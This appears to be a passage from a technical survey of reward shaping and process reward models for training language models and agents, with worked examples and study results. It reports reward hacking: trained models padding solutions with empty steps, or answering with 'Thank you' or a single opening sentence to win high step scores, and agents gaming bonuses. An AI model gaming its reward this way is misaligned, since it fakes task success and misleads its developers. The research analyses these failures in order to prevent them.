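Another approach builds the reward model so that its score is already a sum over tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a response y by comparing two language models, one that they train and a fixed reference:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models assign to the response, and β is a positive constant. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term for each token. Suppose β is 1 and the trained model gives three tokens 2, 0.5 and 4 times the probability that the reference does. The tokens receive 0.69, −0.69 and 1.39, for a total of 1.39. Unlike ABC, the method can penalise one token and reward another in the same response.

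Training needs a label for each whole response, such as whether the final answer is correct, but no labels for individual steps. One version converts the total into a probability of correctness, here 80%, and adjusts the model to fit the labels.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after each token is a kind of average, weighted toward high scores, of the final scores that the reference model's possible continuations would receive. With β = 1, two equally likely continuations with scores of 0 and 2 give a running total of 1.43, compared with an ordinary average of 1. The running total therefore works like a value function, and each token's reward is the change in that total.

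In tests, these models chose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. They outperformed a baseline whose step labels came from sampling many continuations from each step, and they used less than a thirty-eighth of the resources for data and training. Adding step labels did not improve them further.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) used the same construction to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, keeps updating the reward model with outcome labels for new responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME adds the token rewards to the outcome reward and compares each response with the average of the others to the same prompt. A model trained with PRIME from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base scored 15.1% higher on average across several reasoning benchmarks than a version with supervised training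 only. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of that model's training data. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole training recipe, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the token rewards.

Each token reward is the change in a running total, as in potential-based shaping without discounting, but this total ends at r(y), the learned score of the whole response, rather than at zero. The token rewards therefore add r(y) to the outcome reward, which can change which response is optimal. For example, if a correct response has a learned score of 0.2 and a wrong one has 1.5, then with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and equal weights, the correct response earns 1.2 and the wrong one 1.5. Subtracting r(y) at the last token would restore invariance. PRIME's regular updates to the reward model may correct such errors during training,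 but they don't guarantee that the optimum stays the same.

The individual token rewards can be unreliable even when the total is right. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the sum over a whole response, but the method then uses the sums over unfinished ones. Scores for every possible response would determine all the token rewards, because next-token probabilities must sum to 1. But real data cover only a tiny fraction of responses, and many ways of dividing the totals among tokens fit those data. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which such token rewards fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. Models trained on step labels have other weaknesses, such as giving some steps undeservedly high scores, which a language model can learn to exploit.

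### A learned shaping term for whole responses

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims that a learned addition to a reward model's score can improve training while provably preserving the optimal policy. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network on preference data from 64 auxiliary tasks. The network reads a numerical summary of the prompt x and the complete response y and returns one number, Φ(x, y). Training then adds 0.3 times this number to the reward model's score.

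For the guarantee, Chu writes the number as a sum of changes in a potential φ over the tokens:

Φ(x, y) = Σ [γφ(text up to token t) − φ(text before token t)]

With γ = 1, this sum reduces to φ(finished response) − φ(prompt alone). The policy chooses the finished response, so the sum still depends on the policy. Chu concludes that it does not, because the sum depends only on the first and last states. The proof needs a final potential of zero, which MeRLa does not impose. For γ below 1, the formula also omits the discounting of later steps, so the intermediate potentials do not cancel.

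Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.0 and 0.9, and φ is 0 for the prompt and the first response and 1 for the second response. The shaped scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the order reverses even though the added term has exactly the form Chu requires.

In practice, MeRLa only penalises the network for departing from this form, and Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero. But even a penalty of zero would not show invariance, because any score for whole responses fits the formula if φ is set to that score divided by γ for finished responses and to zero for everything else. The small penalty that Chu reports at the end of training, 0.0034, is therefore not evidence of invariance.

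Requiring a final potential of zero would repair the theorem for γ = 1, but it would also make the method useless, because it would add the same amount to the total reward of every response to a given prompt. Chu's main experiments use GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the group's average, so this constant would cancel.

With LLaMA-3-8B, MeRLa reportedly raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%, averaged over three runs. An invariant addition could not have affected GRPO, so these gains must come from changes in how the reward ranks responses, which means that MeRLa improves results by changing the objective. The network learns from preferences, as the reward model does, and probably corrects some of the reward model's errors.

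## Step scores as rewards for reasoning models

A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem, unlike the helpfulness of a summary, if the developers already know the correct answer. Training can then use the outcome reward directly, with no reward model in between. Many developers have tried to speed up this training by adding a process reward model's score for each step. Because the task reward stays in the sum, the 1999 theorem could apply, but most methods break one of its conditions, some on purpose.

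### Reasoning as a decision process

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe written reasoning as a Markov decision process whose actions are whole steps instead of tokens, with each line of a solution counted as a step. The state is still the text so far, and each action changes it deterministically by adding a step, whereas a tool-using agent's next state also depends on what the tool returns.

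The discount factor is usually 1. As in other tasks that end, the guarantee requires a final potential of zero, even for responses cut off at a length limit.

Solutions can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts solutions to simple school problems at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult math competition. Since GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, a mistaken step that the model later corrects gets as much credit as the step that solves the problem.

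Process reward models can tell such steps apart, but Liu and colleagues distinguish models that judge whether a step is correct from models that estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from there. An estimate of success is a natural choice of potential because it approximates a value function. A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer to the answer, so a correctness score is not a natural choice.

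### Adding, differencing and taking the minimum

Suppose a model writes two solutions to the same problem. One has three steps, each scored 0.9, and reaches the right answer. The other has ten steps, each scored 0.6, and reaches a wrong answer. Adding the step scores to the outcome reward gives the correct solution a total of 3 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.7 and the wrong one 10 × 0.6 = 6.

The potential-based form rewards changes in the score instead. If the potential is 0.5 for the bare problem and zero at the end, the correct solution earns 0.4 on its first step, nothing on its second, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on its last. The wrong one earns 0.1 on its first step, nothing on the next eight, and −0.6 on its last. The totals, 0.5 and −0.5, equal the outcome rewards of 1 and 0 minus the starting potential.

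A third option is to add only the lowest score in the solution.

| Use of the step scores | Correct solution, 3 steps | Wrong solution, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of scores added | 3.7 | 6 |
| Differences added, final potential zero | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minimum score added | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The minimum step score does not grow with the number of steps, but it isn't potential-based. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a correct solution earns at least 1 with the outcome reward included and a wrong one earns at most 1, so some correct solution is always among the best. But the minimum favours some correct solutions over others, so the set of optimal policies can shrink. Without the outcome reward, there may be no correct solution among the best, since a correct solution with one step scored 0.4 earns less than a wrong one whose steps all score 0.7.

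### Padding for points

A model trained on summed step scores can learn to write more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on mathematics problems with PPO, which learns a value function alongside the policy. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus a score for each step from a process reward model. After one pass through the problems, it solved 11.2% of the MATH benchmark, down from 24.9% before training. Training with only the reward for correct answers raised its accuracy to 30.6%.

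The model had started filling its solutions with short, useless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote some sensible headings and then lines such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", or just an emoji. These lines scored 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the response earned 146 in total, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

The way Gao and colleagues labelled their data may have contributed. They sampled eight continuations from each step and marked the step as correct if any reached the right answer. This procedure will often mark an empty remark as correct, because the remark leaves the problem as solvable as before.

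They also added nonsense or repeated steps to a correct solution and compared its reward with the original's. Summing the step scores gave the padded versions much higher rewards, and a fixed penalty per step didn't reliably prevent this. Averaging the scores still favoured a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

### What the safe form can still do

Potential-based rewards rule out this kind of padding because their total does not depend on the number of steps. But they also leave little for the step scores to teach. To see why, consider a plain policy gradient, the basis of PPO and GRPO. After each attempt, it adjusts the language model's parameters by the sum, over all steps, of

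G_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the step a_t that the model wrote in state s_t, and ∇log π is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make that step more likely. G_t is the reward from that step to the end. With the outcome reward R alone, G_t = R. With potential-based rewards and a final potential of zero, the later potentials cancel and

G_t = R − Φ(s_t)

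The potential Φ(s_t) depends only on the text before the step, so it is the same whichever step the model writes next. Averaged over the possible steps, its contribution to the update is

−Φ(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −Φ(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = −Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise them all. A potential therefore acts as a baseline, which can change how noisy the updates are but not their average.

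For example, suppose the model is equally likely to write step A, which always leads to the right answer, or step B, which does so 80% of the time. One parameter controls the choice, and each attempt moves it by half of G_t, up after A and down after B. Without a potential, the average update is 0.05 in favour of A, with a variance of about 0.22. With a potential of 0.9, the true chance of success, the average is still 0.05 but the variance falls to 0.02. The model can therefore learn to prefer A from far fewer attempts.

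A bad potential raises the variance instead. On a harder problem, A might succeed 10% of the time and B never. The average update is then 0.025 and the variance about 0.012. If the process reward model overrates the text so far, giving it a score of 0.9, the average stays at 0.025 but the variance rises to about 0.19, roughly 16 times as high.

PPO already subtracts a learned value estimate from the return. If that estimate is accurate for the shaped reward, both terms include −Φ(s), so the potential cancels. The potential can therefore help only while the value estimate is inaccurate, much as it served as a starting guess for the values in tabular Q-learning.

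In the standard form of GRPO, adding potential-based rewards from a process reward model does not change the updates. These rewards lower the total reward of every response to a problem by the same amount, Φ(problem), so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Reducing noise can still be worthwhile on its own. Zhang describes VinePPO, which replaces PPO's learned value function with estimates made by sampling several continuations from a point in the solution and counting how many succeed. Subtracting this estimate from the outcome reward is the baseline calculation above, using a good approximation to the ideal potential. VinePPO outperformed ordinary PPO on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, but the extra continuations require a lot of computation.

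The derivation also means that the safe form cannot teach a model to reason validly when invalid reasoning reaches the right answer just as often, because the average update depends only on the outcome. A developer who wants valid steps for their own sake has to change the objective.

### How step scores escape the theorem

A potential-based reward can lose its guarantee when developers process it further. A common example is normalisation, in which the program subtracts the average reward per step from every step's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Consider two correct solutions, one with three steps and one with ten, each with a potential-based total of 0.5. The average over all 13 steps is about 0.077. Subtracting it from every step leaves the short solution with a total of 0.27 and the long one with −0.27, although they were equally good. If both solutions are wrong and total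 −0.5, the subtraction leaves the short one with −0.27 and the long one with 0.27. The model therefore learns to make its correct solutions shorter and its wrong ones longer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar bias in practice. When they subtracted the group's average step reward from each step, solutions with more steps lost more reward. The language model eventually put its whole solution into one step, leaving no separate steps to score. They fixed this by subtracting a baseline at each token instead, scaled by the maximum length of a response rather than its actual length.

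A more direct way around this is to add the score to the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action is than average. Suppose the model is equally likely to write step A, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 and leads to the right answer 60% of the time, or step B, which leaves the score at 0.5 and succeeds 70% of the time. If the changes in score enter the reward, A gains 0.4 at once, but 0.9 is subtracted when the solution ends. The expected reward is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 after A and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 after B, so training favors B.

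If the changes are added to the advantage instead, A's credit is −0.05 + 0.4 = 0.35 and B's is 0.05 + 0 = 0.05, so the model learns to prefer A. The loss of 0.9 still occurs, but it lowers only the credit of the final step, whichever one the model writes, not the credit of the step that inflated the score.

### Clipping and differencing

Clipping, one of two remedies Gao and colleagues proposed for padding, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.3 gets −0.4. Since no step can receive a positive reward, adding steps can't increase the total. But clipping can penalise a correct solution for steps that the process reward model wrongly scores below the threshold.

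Their second remedy, Delta, looks like potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns only the outcome reward. From any earlier step onward, the rewards add up to

score of this step + weighted outcome reward

This total cannot grow with the number of steps. However, the remaining score is for the step the model has just written, rather than the text before it, so it is not a baseline. The effect is the same as adding each step's score to its advantage. In the example above, A would earn 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and B 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so the model would again prefer the worse step. The weight of 5 on the outcome limits this danger, raising the totals to 3.9 for A and 4.0 for B and putting B narrowly ahead.

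The table shows how Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct did on MATH after training with each reward. Except where noted, the figures are for the final model, after five passes through the training problems.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 |
| Outcome and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Outcome and summed step scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
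| Outcome and normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.66 |
| Outcome and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| Outcome and clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Outcome and differenced scores | 30.68 |
| Outcome and scores both clipped and differenced | 31.44 |

The learned score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because the outcome reward already provides the same information more accurately. Normalisation only delayed the collapse. Clipping and differencing prevented it, but the best combination beat the outcome reward by less than one percentage point.

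The results were similar for five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When each model wrote its most probable answer, the combination changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.7 points compared with the outcome reward alone. When the models sampled their answers at random, it raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The remedies therefore made step scores safe enough to use, but these results do not show that step scores add much to the outcome reward.

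### Progress as another model sees it

Setlur and colleagues obtained larger gains by scoring each step on its progress, meaning the change in the probability of reaching the right answer. Because transitions are deterministic, a step's progress is the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, which is a difference of potentials. They cite the 1999 paper as the starting point for their design.

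It matters whose probability is used. If it is that of the model in training, progress equals the model's own advantage. Setlur and colleagues point out that adding this advantage multiplies the average update by a constant, so the model learns nothing new from it. They therefore estimate progress with a separate model, the prover, which tries to complete the solution from each step.

A prover can't distinguish good steps from bad ones if it is so strong that it succeeds after any step, or so weak that it fails after every step. A simple way to build a suitable prover is to let the original model make K attempts and count a success if any is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step gets a score of 0.25 instead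 of the 0.1 it would get with a single attempt. With K = 100, both chances are almost 1 and the score is close to zero.

The update credits each step with

Q(s, a) + α × (the prover's progress on this step)

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step and α is a weight. Later progress does not enter the credit, so the terms don't cancel and the method escapes the theorem. This gives the prover real influence, for better or worse. It can reward a promising step that the trained model can't yet exploit. But suppose the trained model succeeds every time after step A and 90% of the time after step B, while the prover's chance falls by 0.15 after A and rises by 0.15 after B. With α = 1, A gets 0.85 and B gets 1.05, so the update favours the worse step.

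In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, training with progress rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than training with outcome rewards and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier process reward models trained on automatic labels had gained only 1 or 2%. The trained models also solved some problems that the original models could not solve in a very large number of attempts, which suggests that the prover helped with exploration. A pure baseline could not have changed the average update in this way.

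### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues observed that developers had long used process reward models to choose the best of many finished solutions, usually judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. In training, however, developers added the step scores up. The researchers' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as credit, and later steps get none.

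PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is a small constant, then sums the results as usual. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 become about 0.002, 0.198 and 0.005. Their sum is 0.205, close to the lowest original score of 0.2.

One of their training examples shows the problem with summing step scores. A solution to a geometry problem began with three steps that planned the work, followed by six that carried it out, several of them wrong. The process reward model gave the planning steps high scores and the errors negative ones. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty steps less likely, which pushed the model toward planning without solving the problem. Using the minimum score instead made all the steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

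Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the minimum form, using the best saved version from each run. In the combined run, only a tenth of the problems came with a known answer. AMC23, one of the five benchmarks, is a set of competition problems.

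| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Minimum step score, plus outcome for a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

Almost all the gain from combining the rewards comes from AMC23. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards performed about equally well. The combination also came first for the other two models, but by smaller margins. The evidence for faster learning is more consistent. With step scores, the models needed about 30% as many updates to match the MATH-500 accuracy they reached with the outcome reward alone. For comparison, a model that other researchers trained from the same base with PRIME averaged 48.9.

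The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With step scores alone, the model's accuracy fell sharply at around update 270 while its scores kept rising. It had started to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave a harmless opening a high score without taking into account that nothing would follow. This happened in every run that used only step scores, but using known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent it.

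Training can still fail when solutions are checked against a known answer. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while keeping the outcome reward. After 360 updates, the model began to produce very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Both the checking program and the process reward model accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

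### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving step scores out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Second, a learned step score "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Third, developers have to keep retraining the model that provides the score, which complicates the process.

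The potential-based form resolves only one of these objections. If the final potential is zero, a language model cannot increase its total reward by exploiting the step scores. But developers still have to divide the reasoning into steps, train a model to score them and keep that model up to date. At best, this makes updates less noisy. With GRPO, which DeepSeek used, even that benefit disappears if each response gets a single total reward.

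DeepSeek did, however, change the objective by adding a reward for sticking to one language, because an earlier version had mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to read.

### When outcome rewards fail in theory

Whether a model needs process rewards can also depend on the learning algorithm. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analysed models that plan a path through a network of nodes. The model receives a start and a target and writes the nodes of a path one by one. It can write any node, but a move between two nodes is legal only if the network links them. The same setup can represent block stacking, where each node is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a permitted move.

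In this setting, Q-learning fails completely with an outcome reward of 1 for reaching the target by an entirely legal path. Wang and colleagues assume that the model's estimates depend only on the target and the current node. A move that doesn't reach the target gets no reward, so Q-learning sets its value to the best value available from the next node. Since the model can write any node next, legal or not, every node appears reachable from every other. All these moves therefore end up with the same value, and the model retains no information about which moves are legal.

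A process reward solves the problem by giving 1 for reaching the target, whatever happened before, and subtracting 1 for each illegal move. The value of a move to an intermediate node then settles at 1 if the move is legal and the target can be reached from there, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. In experiments with a small neural network and a map of 100 nodes, Q-learning with the outcome reward ended near zero accuracy. With the process reward, it found correct paths and did better on new pairs of nodes than a policy gradient method did.

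This process reward is not potential-based. If legal moves earn nothing from a potential, all nodes connected by legal moves must have the same potential, so illegal moves between them would earn nothing either. The best plans are still the same as with the outcome reward, because a legal path earns 1 and any path with an illegal move earns at most 0. The penalty can be this simple because the designer knows exactly which moves are illegal, whereas in a process reward model for mathematics, the correctness of each step has to be estimated.

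With the outcome reward and no process rewards, the model trained by policy gradient reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but it gradually lost variety until it produced only one path for each pair. A model that produces many correct paths and a model that produces only one are both optimal under the outcome reward, so policy invariance does not favour either.

### High scores without correct answers

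Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested training with step scores as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using two process reward models in separate runs. One, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks for errors, and the reward was its lowest step score.

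With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no errors, so its lowest step score is perfect. The high rewards are striking, but low accuracy alone would not be surprising, because AIME problems are very hard for such a small model.

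Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the trained model's improvement came from style.

The Qwen model had looked much more robust in an earlier test, in which the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. Such strings raised the smaller Skywork model's scores from 0.24 to 0.95 and also worked on problems outside the search. The same search failed against the Qwen model. Yet ordinary training produced a policy that exploited the Qwen model within 100 updates, so a reward model that withstands one kind of attack may still fail as a training signal.

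Potential-based shaping could not have repaired the run with the Qwen model, because it would have kept the one-sentence reply optimal.

### Making the outcome a condition

Later surveys do not show a general advantage for step scores in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often beat outcome models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when a language model trains on their scores. Some comparisons favour outcome rewards, while in others, combining process and outcome rewards raises accuracy in mathematics.

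Several newer methods limit how step scores affect training. Liu and colleagues describe VPPO, which uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, then rewards the steps before the error and penalises those after it. PROF leaves the reward unchanged and uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on, keeping correct solutions with high step scores and wrong ones with low step scores. PAPO compares reasoning quality only among correct responses.

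Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also give the process reward only when the outcome is correct. Their models judge which of two responses is better and explain why. A wrong choice gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets 1 plus up to λ for an explanation that matches a human's, where λ is between 0 and 1. A wrong choice therefore always gets less than a correct one, however good its explanation.

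But a model that is not always right can still gain reward by giving up some accuracy. With λ = 1, a style of judging that is right 90% of the time but never produces good explanations gets an average reward of 0.9. One that is right 60% of the time and always produces good explanations gets 1.2. With λ = 0.4, the second style would get 0.84, less than the first.

This extra reward deliberately changes the objective, because the outcome reward is a poor measure of judging. With only two choices, a model can often guess the right one. In tests, 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet came with flawed explanations. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by accident. Two judging models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave better explanations and chose more accurately when trained with the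 added reward than when trained on the outcome alone.

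## Turn-by-turn feedback for language agents

A model solving a mathematics problem writes the whole transcript itself, but a language agent's transcript also includes text from its environment. The agent writes a response that calls a tool, the environment returns a web page, a test result or an error message, and the agent responds to that. Zhang counts each complete response as one action and says typical tasks take 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. An outcome reward gives a wrong tool call on turn 3 the same credit as the dozens of correct calls that follow it, so feedback along the way is even more attractive than in mathematics.

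### The transcript as the state

Tools make the next state unpredictable, because a website may time out or a user may change their mind. The 1999 theorem allows for this, since it holds for any transition probabilities. But it assumes that the agent knows what state it is in, and a language agent sees only part of the state. It does not know what is in a closed drawer, or which records a database holds until it queries the database.

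The usual remedy is to treat the whole transcript as the state. Each turn adds the agent's response and the environment's reply to the transcript, and the probability of each reply depends only on the previous transcript and the response. Any score of the transcript so far can therefore serve as a potential.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, rewards are not discounted, and its transcript starts with a potential of 0.2. Reading the error message raises the potential to 0.5, a search that times out lowers it to 0.4, and a repair raises it to 0.9. Submitting the repair ends the attempt and sets the potential to zero. The shaping rewards are 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. If the search had succeeded and raised the potential to 0.7, the rewards would have been 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.9, which also add up to −0.2.

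The potential can even use facts the agent cannot see, such as whether a hidden test would currently pass. These facts are fixed before the agent chooses its next response, so on average the potential lowers the value of every possible response by the same amount.

Hidden facts make it harder to find a good score. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from a text record whether an action helps or harms. Suppose half of a company's customers have old accounts and half have new ones, but the transcripts never show which. In past conversations, the agent always used tool A on new accounts and tool B on old ones, and it solved every case. This record fits two possibilities. If A works on all accounts and B only on old ones, A's average success rate is higher by 0.5. If B works on all accounts and A only on new ones, B's is higher by the same amount. The transcripts are the same either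 way, so a judge that learns from them cannot tell which tool deserves more credit.

### Time limits, retrained judges and unusable scores

Developers limit how long an agent can work. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stopped attempts after 50 steps in household tasks and 15 in online shopping. If the potential is not zero at the cutoff, the agent can gain by never finishing. Suppose an agent could buy a product now with a 60% chance of being right, for an expected reward of 0.6. It could also keep browsing until time runs out, when a judge scores the promising but unfinished transcript at 0.8. If that score is kept as the final potential, browsing earns 0.8 and buying 0.6, ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both. Setting the final potential to zero reduces the reward for browsing to zero.

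Ordinary bonuses have the same weakness even without a cutoff error. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending. A bonus that the agent can collect only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which attempt scores higher. Suppose success is worth 1, and an agent succeeds 70% of the time if it skips a certain page and 50% of the time if it opens it. With a single bonus of 0.3 for opening the page, the expected total is 0.8 for opening it and 0.7 for skipping it, so the plan that succeeds less often scores higher.

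Retraining the judge during the run creates a different risk. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps improving its potential function throughout training. This is safe only if the program follows Devlin and Kudenko's rule that the score subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the score that state received when the agent arrived. Scoring each finished attempt with a frozen judge meets this requirement, but scoring turns live while the judge is being updated may not.

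A language model that supplies the potential may also fail to return a usable number. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) asks for a score between 0 and 1 and forces stray values into that range. It warns that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the outputs are malformed or out of range. Forcing a score into range keeps the shaping potential-based, because the transcript still has a single score. But if the program skips the reward for a turn with an unusable score, the remaining terms no longer cancel. The paper also notes that the theorem does not cover Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model designs a general dense reward, so a bad design can change the optimal policy.

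### Bonuses for good habits

Developers often think an agent should work in certain ways, such as checking its answer before submitting it. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) examines whether to reward such habits. A harness is the program around a language model that determines how the model interacts with its environment. In the paper's harness, a small controller chooses the next operation from seven (observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit), and the language model, which receives no training, carries it out.

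Their invariance theorem covers tasks with at most H steps, no discounting and a final reward for the quality of the result. The potentials may differ from step to step, but they must be bounded and equal zero at step H. Under these conditions, the shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, as other potential-based shaping does. Letting the potential vary by step also accounts for the cutoff at step H, because the same situation can have a positive potential at step 10 and zero at step H.

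Yi and Song also prove that a bonus for an action can change the optimum. In their counterexample, the agent chooses once between submitting, which leads to a good result worth 1, and checking, which leads to a bad result worth 0. A bonus of 1.2 for checking raises its total to 1.2, so the agent checks and fails the task.

The bonus in this example has to exceed the whole task reward, and a designer might notice one that large. Much smaller bonuses are enough when the agent can collect them repeatedly. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success after three tool calls and can make up to 14. Each call after the third clutters the transcript and lowers the chance of success by two percentage points.

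| Tool calls before submitting | Outcome reward alone | With 0.1 per call | With 0.1 per call, taken back at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 2.08 | 0.68 |

The best plan under the bonus uses all 14 calls and succeeds only 68% of the time. Any bonus above 0.02 per call has this effect because it outweighs the harm from one more call. The last column uses a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of calls so far, and this potential falls to zero when the agent submits. The agent still receives 0.1 after each call, but the ranking of the plans does not change.

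Yi and Song used no shaping in their own experiments. They set every potential to zero and trained the controller on logged attempts, giving more weight to those that scored above the average for the same task. Across six kinds of task, the trained controller checked its work before submitting in 113 of 1,080 test episodes, compared with 1 before training, even though it received no separate bonus for checking. Across those six and two further settings, the average score changed by between −1.3 and +18.2 points. Forcing a check before every submission changed it by only −2.3 to +0.3 points. Checking therefore seems to have little value as a fixed habit, which supports their case against rewarding it directly. The evidence from coding is less clear, because the scoring rules behind its 10-point gain give credit for testing and checking.

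### An experiment with potential-based turn rewards

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, define a potential-based reward on the whole transcript and test it against an ordinary progress score. The potential-based reward leaves the best actions unchanged under the usual conditions, which are that the potentials are bounded and fall to zero at the end, and that the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return.

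Wu and colleagues also give a looser condition for other process rewards. After every transcript, every action that is best under the process reward must also be best for the outcome. This always holds if the process reward's action values differ from the outcome values by less than half the gap between the highest outcome value and the next lower one. If that gap is always at least 0.1, errors below 0.05 are harmless. These are errors in the total future reward, so small errors on separate turns can add up to more than the limit.

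In the test task, the agent has to identify a hidden target. It can call tools that return noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call, or give an answer, which ends the attempt. The task is small enough for a program to compute the best policy exactly.

A score for immediate progress can mislead an agent. Suppose answer A has a probability of 80% and answer B has 20%, and a test gives the right result 75% of the time. One result in favour of B raises its probability only to 43%, so A remains the better answer whatever a single test shows. Two such results raise it to 69%, which makes B the better answer. Running two tests therefore raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to about 86%. If each test reduces the reward by 2%, the expected reward is 0.83, compared with 0.80 for answering at once. An agent that considers only the progress from its next call still answers at once, because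 one test reduces the reward without changing the decision.

Wu and colleagues trained a small network with each of three rewards. The first was the outcome alone. The second was only the immediate gain in a verifier's confidence, after costs. The third added potential-based shaping to the outcome. The potential was the probability of the best answer, reduced for costs so far, plus a small arbitrary term included to test whether errors in the potential would matter. The table shows what the trained networks chose in 1,024 situations where the best policy and a one-step rule disagree.

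| Reward | Agreed with the best policy | Agreed with the one-step rule |
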